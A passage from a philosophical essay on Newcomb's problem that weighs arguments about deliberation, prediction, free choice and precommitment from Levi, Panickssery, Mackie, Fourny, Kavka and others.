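Yang Liu and Huw Price defend Levi's view in *Heart of DARCness* (2019). They reply to Hájek's complaint that your probabilities would vanish when you started to deliberate and reappear when you stopped. In their example, a detective, Marple, was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, which she is still considering. It would be misleading to say she is 75% confident now, but she hasn't reached a new figure. Liu and Price think that deliberation similarly suspends your view about what you will do. They accept that someone could still call the old figure her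 credence, so the dispute is partly about words.

Liu and Price say the same about Joyce in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019). He counts as beliefs some states that Ramsey would have counted as intentions. But he also holds that a rational agent who is still deliberating may ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price think this captures most of what attracts people to Levi's view.

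Katia Vavova, in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), likewise thinks Hájek misses the most plausible version of the view and a real puzzle behind it. If a friend asks whether you will come to his wedding, you don't normally answer by counting the weddings you have missed. Even if you know the number, it doesn't give you a reason to go or to stay at home. But if you were also ordering the food, it would be unwise to ignore it.

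### Open as far as you know

People who think that "ought" implies "can", and who doubt that a predicted player can do otherwise, may conclude that advising her is pointless. One reply is that her choice may need to be open only as far as she knows. In the sealed game, the predictor knows what she will do, but she doesn't, so she can still use advice.

This explains why she can deliberate, but it doesn't show that she can do whatever the advice recommends. If you are wondering whether to leave a room and don't know that someone has locked the door, leaving is open as far as you know. It makes sense to think about leaving, but you can't leave. This kind of openness lets you ask what you should do, but whether an answer is true may depend on facts you don't know.

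The transparent game raises the opposite difficulty. A player who sees the million and fully trusts the predictor knows she will take one box, so taking both is not a possibility as far as she knows. Yet the $1,000 is within reach, and she might well ask why she shouldn't take it. Once she takes that question seriously, she has less reason to be sure she will leave the money, and so less reason to be sure the predictor is right this time. The same would be true if her information came from someone who could see the future, because she can rely on an announcement about her own choice only as far as she can rely on herself not to defy it.

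You can therefore know what you will do and still reconsider, though knowing may leave you with no reason to. If you are only almost sure, both acts remain open even by Levi's standard of serious possibility.

### What is the two-boxer trying to get?

Suppose a player in the sealed game has more or less decided to take both boxes. *Two-boxing is irrational* argues that she has no intelligible aim. A one-boxer can say she is trying to get a million, but the two-boxer can't say she is trying to get the most money, because she expects to get more if she takes one box. Her aim must be to get more than she *would* get if she took one box.

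According to the paper, an aim we can state only with a counterfactual isn't enough to justify an act. Together with the agent's beliefs, it has to produce an aim we can state without a counterfactual. The paper's example is a businessman obsessed with doing better than his rival would have done in his place. He can make $900,000 easily, $2 million honestly but with effort, or $3 million dishonestly. He believes his rival would have made $1 million. Together, his obsession and this belief give him the aim of making more than $1 million, which rules out the easy deal but doesn't help him choose between the other two.

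The two-boxer believes that the opaque box is empty, so she thinks she would get nothing if she took it alone. Her counterfactual aim therefore produces the plain aim of getting more than nothing. But all her evidence still indicates that if she takes one box, she will get a million. That is also more than nothing, so her plain aim gives her no reason to prefer two boxes.

The paper mainly discusses a player who is certain that she will take both boxes. She gives one-boxing a probability of zero, so the probability of the million given one-boxing is undefined, and the paper has to argue that she still has no reason to deny what she believed before. The paper notes that for a player who is only almost sure, that probability stays as high as it was. Suppose she is 99% sure that she will take both boxes and the predictor is right 99% of the time. She then thinks there is only about a 2% chance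 that the box is full, but that the chance is 99% if she takes one box.

So the argument doesn't need a player who already knows what she will do, and it is clearer without one. But a two-boxer can state a plain aim: she wants the $1,000 in the transparent box as well as whatever is in the other. Only taking both boxes achieves this. A one-boxer will reply that people want as much money as possible, not those particular banknotes, and that people who leave the $1,000 behind end up with more. The two sides then disagree again about whether to judge "more" by the evidence or by what the act causes.

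The paper's principle also gives bad advice in cases like Nozick's gene story. Imagine a gene that causes severe headaches in old age and also inclines people to take a certain tablet in youth. If you have the gene, the tablet will reduce your bad days from ten a month to eight. If you don't, you will have no bad days, and the tablet will do nothing. You decide to take it, so you now think you probably have the gene. Your aim is to have fewer bad days than you would without the tablet, which produces the plain aim of having fewer than ten. But most people who don't take the tablet have none, so by the paper's reasoning you can't justify taking it. Yet it can't hurt you, and it will spare you two bad days a month if you have the gene.

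A one-boxer could reply that the gene works by making you want the tablet. Once you notice that you want it, you learn nothing more about the gene from choosing. Gallow mentions a similar defence of EDT by Ellery Eells, known as the tickle defence. But the gene might affect you in a way you can't notice, just as a predictor may have noticed something about you that you can't. Even then you should take the tablet, so a one-boxer needs a different reason for leaving the $1,000.

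## The wired circuit: a free choice or a predicted one

One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about what the player should do, but both assume that she has a choice. Nina Panickssery (2025), in *Decision theory when you can't make decisions*, rejects this assumption. She compares the player to a circuit. Once an engineer has wired it, anyone who can read the diagram can work out whether it will output 0 or 1 at noon, and it makes no sense to ask which it should choose. Panickssery thinks the same is true of asking what a person should choose right now if a predictor can already tell what she will do. In her view, Newcomb's problem looks like a paradox only because we describe a player who has no free choice and then keep pretending that she does.

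Her argument is a dilemma:

1. If something can predict your act better than chance, however hard you try to prevent it, you have no free will over that act.
2. Suppose you do have free will over how many boxes you take. If the predictor expected one box, you can trick it by taking both. If it expected both, you may as well take both. So you should take both.
3. Suppose you don't have free will over it. Then you are either the type who takes one box or the type who takes both, and there is nothing to decide. You can only hope to be the first type.
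4. So if you have a choice, you should take both boxes, and if you have none, it is pointless to ask what you should do.

Panickssery leaves open whether free will exists in general. Step 1 is a test for particular acts.

### Trying to be unpredictable

Suppose a friend predicts that you will get out of bed tomorrow, and you do. According to Panickssery, this doesn't show that you were unfree, because you weren't trying to prove your friend wrong. Now suppose the friend bets you $100,000 that she can predict each day for the next month which side of the bed you will get out of the following day, with more than 75% accuracy. If she wins, Panickssery concludes that you weren't choosing sides freely, since you couldn't be random even with that much money at stake.

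You could have beaten your friend by tossing a coin every morning. The test therefore measures how well you can behave at random, and it is strange to call that freedom. Suppose two neighbours accept the bet, and one wins by tossing a coin while the other follows her whims and loses. Panickssery would have to call only the first free, although each got out of bed on whichever side she liked.

Readers who commented on Panickssery's essay complained that the word "try" was unclear, and that "no matter how hard you try" assumes a conflict between you and the predictor, which Newcomb's problem usually doesn't involve. One-boxers hope that the predictor has read them correctly. By Panickssery's own test, its success with them doesn't show that they were unfree, just as your friend's correct prediction that you would get up doesn't show that you were. Two-boxers would profit from a mistake, but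 they needn't be trying to cause one. So we can't infer from the predictor's record how well it would do against people who were trying their best to fool it.

A player can pass the test by tossing a coin, since nobody can foresee how many boxes she will take. But under Nozick's rules, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects her to rely on a random event, so she will get either nothing or $1,000, which is $500 on average. Being unpredictable helps when somebody wants to use the prediction against you, as a goalkeeper does when you take a penalty. But Newcomb's predictor gives a million dollars to people whose choice it can foresee, provided they choose one box.

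### Sorted groups

Panickssery's other example is a prisoner's dilemma for a group. An algorithm has watched you for years and has grouped you with people of your type, either cooperators or defectors. Each of you must cooperate or defect without talking to the others. If everyone cooperates, each person gets $100. If only some people defect, they get $200 each and the cooperators get nothing. If everyone defects, nobody gets anything.

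Being a cooperator is clearly better, since groups of cooperators get paid and groups of defectors don't. But Panickssery points out that if you can choose freely, you can behave like a perfect cooperator for years and then defect at the last minute. If someone objects that the algorithm would have foreseen this, she thinks they are describing a world in which people can't change their type in the moment.

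The example depends on how accurate the sorting is. Suppose that half of all people cooperate and the algorithm puts nine in ten people in the right kind of group. If the groups are pairs, a cooperator's partner cooperates 82% of the time, so cooperating brings $82 on average and defecting brings $36. If you cooperate in a group of ten, the other nine all cooperate only about 35% of the time, so cooperating brings about $35 on average and defecting about $130. EDT would then recommend defecting, as CDT does. The example reproduces the two theories' disagreement in Newcomb's problem only if the groups are very small or the algorithm is close to perfect.

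### Mackie's seer

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, reached a similar conclusion by a longer route. He called the predictor the seer and reduced the million to $10,000, because nearly everyone could make good use of $10,000 but it is hard to say whether a million would be a blessing or a curse. (With his figures, EDT recommends one box only if the seer is right more than 55% of the time.) Mackie then considered how the seer might have come by such a good record:

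| How the seer succeeds | What the player should do |
|---|---|
| A hidden trapdoor removes the money if she reaches for the $1,000 | Take one box |
| Her choice causes the earlier prediction | Take one box |
| The seer learns from her choices in earlier rounds | Take one box |
| The seer reads her character, which she can still shape beforehand | Become someone who takes one box |
| She can reliably fool the seer | Seem to be a one-boxer, then take both |
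| The seer hypnotises players into doing what it predicted | Take both if she could, but she can't |
| Her character has already fixed her choice, and the seer knows her character | Nothing, since she has no choice left to make |
| The seer has been lucky, or uses a method that she may be able to escape | Take both boxes |

Mackie enjoyed the case in which the player can fool the seer. If the game lasts several rounds, he wrote, the player must appear each time as a reformed character who has given up taking both boxes, and then yield to temptation again.

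Neal reports that Mackie called the question of what to do "idle" if the player's earlier character determines her choice, though he softened this for cases where her character doesn't rigidly determine it. The story seems to require that the player can take either option, that her choice doesn't affect what is in the box, and that the seer will almost certainly be right. Mackie thought no conceivable situation meets all three requirements. Panickssery's dilemma is quicker because she considers only whether the player is free, not the mechanisms.

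Neal's own predictor looks up what other people in the player's category did, which is a reason to doubt that Mackie's verdict covers every version of the game. The player can take either option and can't affect the box, yet the predictor, though far from perfect, is right more often than not. A statistician who knows that 60% of engineers take one box can predict that the next engineer will too, with a better than even chance of being right. Her success is no reason to think that engineers lack free will.

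*Newcomb's problem is incoherent* (Coelho, 2026) restates Mackie's view that the problem can't arise. In an earlier blog post, Coelho gives a dilemma much like Panickssery's. To count on the prediction while deciding, you must know that your act will match it without relying on any evidence about which act you will perform. You could know this only through a law connecting what determines the prediction with what determines the act. Coelho argues that if this law bypasses your deliberation, you have no decision to make, but if your deliberation makes a difference, you can no longer know that the act will match.

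The second half of this is wrong. Before you add up a restaurant bill, you can be confident that your total will match the waiter's, because you know that you both add carefully. You don't know either number yet, and you still have to do the sum. A Newcomb player has less to go on, since careful people disagree about how many boxes to take. But the predictor's record with people who thought hard about the question gives her some evidence of the same kind.

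### Does freedom make the predictor wrong?

In step 2, Panickssery assumes that a free player can trick the predictor. Nothing stops the player from taking both boxes after the predictor has predicted that she will take one, but her freedom doesn't make this outcome likely. Nearly everyone who has taken both boxes has found the opaque one empty, and those people were as free as she is. If she thinks this record applies to her, EDT still recommends taking one box, even if she is free.

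Panickssery needs one of two further assumptions to get from "I am free" to "I should take both". She could assume that a free choice has no connection with the prediction. Both theories then recommend taking both boxes, but the predictor is no longer good at predicting this player. Or she could rely on the dominance argument. She does quote the philosopher Michael Huemer, who holds that a goal gives you a reason to cause its satisfaction but no reason to give yourself evidence of it. This is the causal theorist's principle, and one-boxers reject it whether or not they believe in free will.

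### Predictable because you reason well

Step 3 has the opposite fault, because it keeps the prediction but removes the options. Richard Jeffrey came to a similar view. According to Joyce, he argued that people in Newcomb's problem can't regard their deliberate choices as causes of outcomes, and so can't see themselves as choosing freely. Joyce thinks Jeffrey overlooked how free people are to believe what they want about their own acts while still deliberating.

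We can also predict people for reasons other than a lack of freedom. If you tell a woman that the mushroom in her hand is deadly, you can be almost sure that she will put it down, because she understands you and wants to live. It would be odd to say that she had no choice. It would be odder to say that you needn't have warned her because she was always going to put it down, since you could predict that only because you were going to warn her.

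A circuit can't take advice, so telling it that 1 would be a better output than 0 doesn't change what it does. For a person, the answer to "What should I do?" often helps produce the act. If a predictor knows that a player will do whatever she concludes she should do, it has to work out what she will conclude, so it can't ignore her reasoning.

In comments on Panickssery's essay, Vladimir Nesov defended a compatibilist view. When a calculator shows 83 for 71 + 12, the sum determines the answer, even if someone predicted it. Likewise, according to Nesov, the player's reasoning determines what she does, and the predictor's forecast depends on that reasoning. He also imagined copying a person into a computer and asking her to make a decision. Her program and its inputs would allow only one result, but she would still have to weigh the considerations to reach it, and Nesov thinks this is what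 we ordinarily mean by choosing.

Panickssery answered that it would be meaningless to discuss whether the calculator should print 83 or 84. But the evaluative "should" applies to a calculator, as it does to a wired circuit. Calculators should add correctly, so one that prints 84 needs repair. The deliberative "should" doesn't apply, because a calculator can't consider whether to print 84. This is a reason to treat it differently from a person, who can consider whether to take the second box, even if physics has settled the outcome in both cases.

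Her better reply was that Nesov had moved to a different level of description. At some level we are all atoms following the laws of physics, and at that level there are no agents or decisions. She thinks decision theory concerns the ordinary procedure of looking at the available options and picking the best one, and that an option must be something you really could choose until you decide. A compatibilist can agree with her about the procedure, but they disagree about whether "could" requires the past and the laws of physics to leave the choice open.

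### If you don't know whether you are free

Panickssery adds an argument for people who can't tell whether an algorithm has settled what they will do. If it has, what they feel they are choosing doesn't matter. If it hasn't, they should take both boxes, because that improves their position. So even someone who only slightly doubts that her choice is predetermined should take both.

Panickssery ignores the possibility that a predetermined player will take one box because she thought it over and decided that she should. The air-raid fatalist similarly forgot that the shelter might be what saves you. If the player's deliberation leads to her choice, how she thinks matters a great deal, even though the choice was predetermined.

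Panickssery's argument also leads to a bad choice in Billy's bet. Suzie wins with Bet 2 if the past and the laws determine that she takes it. Suppose she is 99% sure that they determine whatever she does. By that argument, she should consider only the remaining 1%, in which nothing has determined her choice. Billy's proposition is then false, so Bet 1 loses $1 and Bet 2 loses $10, and she should take Bet 1. But in the other 99% of cases, Bet 1 still loses $1 and Bet 2 wins $1. Over all cases, Bet 2 gains 89 cents on average. A person who is nearly certain of determinism can't sensibly decide by considering only what would happen if it were false.

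### What "should" needs from "can"

Panickssery's third step relies on the principle that "should" implies "can". She writes that if you couldn't have decided otherwise, all questions about what you should decide are moot. The principle is attractive because it would be unfair to tell a man that he should have rescued a swimmer if he was handcuffed to a railing at the time.

But "can" has several meanings, and the principle is more attractive on some than on others. On the strictest meaning, you can do something only if the whole past and the laws of nature permit it. If determinism is true, people can then do only what they actually do. A driver who ran a red light because she was reading a message couldn't have stopped, so it would be false that she should have. Nobody would ever have failed to do what they should. Anyone persuaded by van Inwagen's consequence argument might accept that,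 but most of us would sooner conclude that "should" requires only a weaker sense of "can".

The weaker one concerns what would happen if the person decided to do it. The driver would have stopped if she had decided to, since her foot and her brakes worked, but the man at the railing could not have reached the swimmer even if he had decided to. A Newcomb player is like the driver, because she will take one box or both depending on which she concludes she should take. Mackie's hypnotised player is different. She will do what the seer suggested whatever she concludes, so advice cannot change what she does.

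This sense of "can" would still be too weak if something prevented the player from reaching any other conclusion. A man with a terror of heights would step onto a glass floor if he decided to, but he may be unable to decide to. The predictor's record is no evidence that the player has a similar inability. Two-boxers change their minds after reading a good argument, as Edmonds did, and a predictor who examined them afterwards would forecast differently.

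We might also apply the principle to outcomes and tell the player to consider only the sums she has the power to get. Terence Horgan constructed two arguments of this kind, which Coelho quotes, and they recommend different acts:

- **For two boxes.** The opaque box is either full or empty. If it is full, you have the power to get $1,001,000 or $1,000,000. If it is empty, you have the power to get $1,000 or nothing. In each case you get the better of the two sums by taking both boxes.
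- **For one box.** You know that your act will match the prediction, and you know this without knowing which act it will be. So you lack the power to make the prediction false. You do have the power to take either one box or two. You therefore have the power to get $1,000,000 by taking one or $1,000 by taking both.

Each argument treats one fact as beyond the player's control, either what is in the box or that the predictor is right, and works out from that what she can do. Horgan wanted to defend one-boxing but concluded that he couldn't show it to be the only rational choice, and that two genuine principles of practical reason were in conflict.

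### Two definitions of free choice

The computer scientist Ghislain Fourny (2019), in *Contingent free choice*, thinks that one-boxers and two-boxers mean different things by a free choice. He defines both meanings formally using the choice's future light cone, which is the region of space and time that a signal from the choice could reach without travelling faster than light. The prediction lies outside this region, which contains everything the choice could cause.

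A choice is an *independent* free choice if it has no connection with anything outside its future light cone. Let *A* be any act the agent might choose and *Q* any claim about what lies outside. Then:

- *Q* ↔ (*A* □→ *Q*), meaning that *Q* is true exactly when it would be true if she did *A*;
- *P*(*Q* | *A*) = *P*(*Q*), meaning that her doing *A* is no evidence for or against *Q*.

A choice is a *contingent* free choice if, for each act she is considering, there is a possible world in which she does it. The past may differ from one such world to another. Fourny regards this as a compatibilist definition. It leaves room for a further assumption, which is that the prediction would have been correct whatever she had done:

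- *A* □→ the predictor expected *A*.

Fourny assigns two boxes to independent free choice and one box to contingent free choice, and he considers both rational.

The definitions are useful, but they don't divide the two sides quite as Fourny suggests. A two-boxer such as Lewis needs only the first condition on independent free choice. The second condition removes the predictor's skill, as Wolpert and Benford's Realist did. Fourny argues that a choice uncorrelated with the past must also satisfy the first condition. He doesn't show that a choice satisfying the first condition must be uncorrelated with the past, and Lewis's position depends on that being false.

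Contingent free choice doesn't by itself support taking one box either. The existence of a possible world in which you take both boxes implies nothing about what the predictor expected there. The case for taking one box depends entirely on the extra assumption about correct predictions, which a compatibilist can decline to make.

Fourny illustrates the assumption with a baker, Peter, who can give Mary a loaf before she pays. If he keeps it, neither gains anything. If he hands it over and she pays, each gains 1. If she leaves without paying, she gains 2 and he loses 1. With independent free choice, Mary wouldn't pay, so Peter keeps the loaf. If he would have predicted her correctly whatever she did, she can reason that she has the loaf only because she is going to pay, since otherwise he wouldn't have given it to her, and so she pays. Fourny adds that it is enough for Mary to believe this,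 and compares her to someone who follows a moral rule. But Mary is in the same position as a player who can see the million, because she already has the loaf and will still have it if she leaves without paying.

Compatibilists disagree about whether to take one box or both. Neal cites a 2018 chapter in which Joyce, who favours taking both, explains how freedom of choice is compatible with the conditions of Newcomb's problem. Carlsmith is also a compatibilist, but he takes one box, for the same reason he would send the money to his distant copy. If the player is free, she has a real question to answer, but being free doesn't determine which choice she should make.

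### Choosing what kind of agent to be

A reply that appeared online in December 2025 accepted most of Panickssery's argument but tried to defend Newcomb's problem. Its author distinguished choosing what to do in the moment from choosing what kind of agent to be. On this view, once a perfect predictor has filled the boxes and left, the player has no real choice about what to do. Before the predictor arrived, though, she may have had a choice about what kind of agent to be, and the problem is still worth discussing as a question about that choice.

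Panickssery largely agreed in the comments. She thought academic decision theorists usually have the first question in mind, while writers on LessWrong, the online forum where she published her essay, switch confusingly between the two. She also saw no need for a single theory that answers both well.

The distinction is sound, but it doesn't support the claim that only the earlier choice is real. According to the reply, the player had no choice in the moment because somebody could predict perfectly what she would do. Suppose a tutor who knew her well could have predicted, a year before, that she would train herself to take one box. By the same reasoning, she had no choice about her training either. If she did have a choice about her training despite being predictable, then her predictability in the moment doesn't show that she had no choice there.

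It is hard to choose what kind of agent to be just by making a resolution. The economist Basil Halperin, whom Panickssery quotes, regards Newcomb's problem as an ordinary conflict between what you want beforehand and what you want in the moment. He wants his future self to eat only half a cookie, but he will eat the whole thing if it is in front of him. He therefore advises readers to commit now to taking one box, perhaps by adopting a moral code. Panickssery agrees that you should do so if you can, but objects that merely saying "I precommit" commits you to nothing. And if you do bind yourself, you have nothing left to decide when you reach the boxes.

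Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows why a resolution may not be enough. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You will know whether you have won before it is time to drink, and you needn't drink to keep the money. You have an excellent reason to form the intention, but you can see that tomorrow you will have no reason to carry it out, which makes it hard to form sincerely. A two-boxer who resolves to take one box has the same difficulty, since she already thinks she will have a reason to take both once the predictor has finished.

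Nesov thinks that nobody needs to have made the commitment, and that you can act now as if you had made every commitment you should have made. He describes this idea as a major motivation for updateless decision theory, a relative of functional decision theory. It tells the player that she can become a one-boxer by taking one box, but it is less clear that she has a reason to. A householder who forgot to buy fire insurance can't collect by behaving as though she had bought it. Nesov could answer that an insurer pays according to what you did before the fire, while the predictor pays according to what you are going to do. The two-boxer would reply that the predictor pays according to what it expected you to do, and that it has already formed that expectation.

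A player could also ask what kind of agent she is when she makes her choice. Schwarz wonders why the defenders of functional decision theory have an agent suppose something mathematically false about her decision function. The agent could instead suppose, "I am the kind of agent who chooses this." That would be an ordinary fact about her, which might be true or false, so she doesn't have to suppose anything mathematically false. If she supposes that she is the kind who takes one box, she can also suppose that the predictor noticed it.

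But once the examination is over, this supposition only ranks kinds of agent, as with choosing a program. To use that ranking as advice, she needs a further reason to act on it, such as the view of Viger and colleagues that the interview and the choice are parts of a single decision.

### Finding out which world you live in

Panickssery summarized Nesov's view as the claim that people discover their choices. On this view, the player reasons, finds out what she was always going to do, and is more or less pleased with the result. Nesov objected that she makes the choice by reasoning, rather than just discovering it. Some people do think about decisions in roughly the way Panickssery described, though. Ahmed has written that picturing a decision as a fork in a road is misleading, and that we should instead picture several roads that were always separate. In this picture, when Suzie takes Bet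 2, she is choosing a world in which Billy's proposition was true millions of years before she was born.

If decisions only reveal which world you live in, then "You should take one box" can mean only that it would be good to find yourself taking it. People often feel this way about things they can't control. A woman waiting for scan results hopes they will be clear, and might say that they *should* be, without advising anyone to do anything.

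A person who is still deciding can't adopt this attitude for long. Suppose you have toothache and want to discover whether you live in a world where you ring the dentist this morning. If you only wait to find out, you won't ring. To make the better discovery, you have to decide to ring. Ahmed's picture allows for this because he still describes the agent as *choosing* between the roads. "Should" can therefore keep its deliberative sense.

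Anyone who accepts this picture then has to explain why some discoveries are worth choosing and others aren't. If the son in Nozick's story took up baseball for the sake of his genes, he could say that he was choosing a road too.
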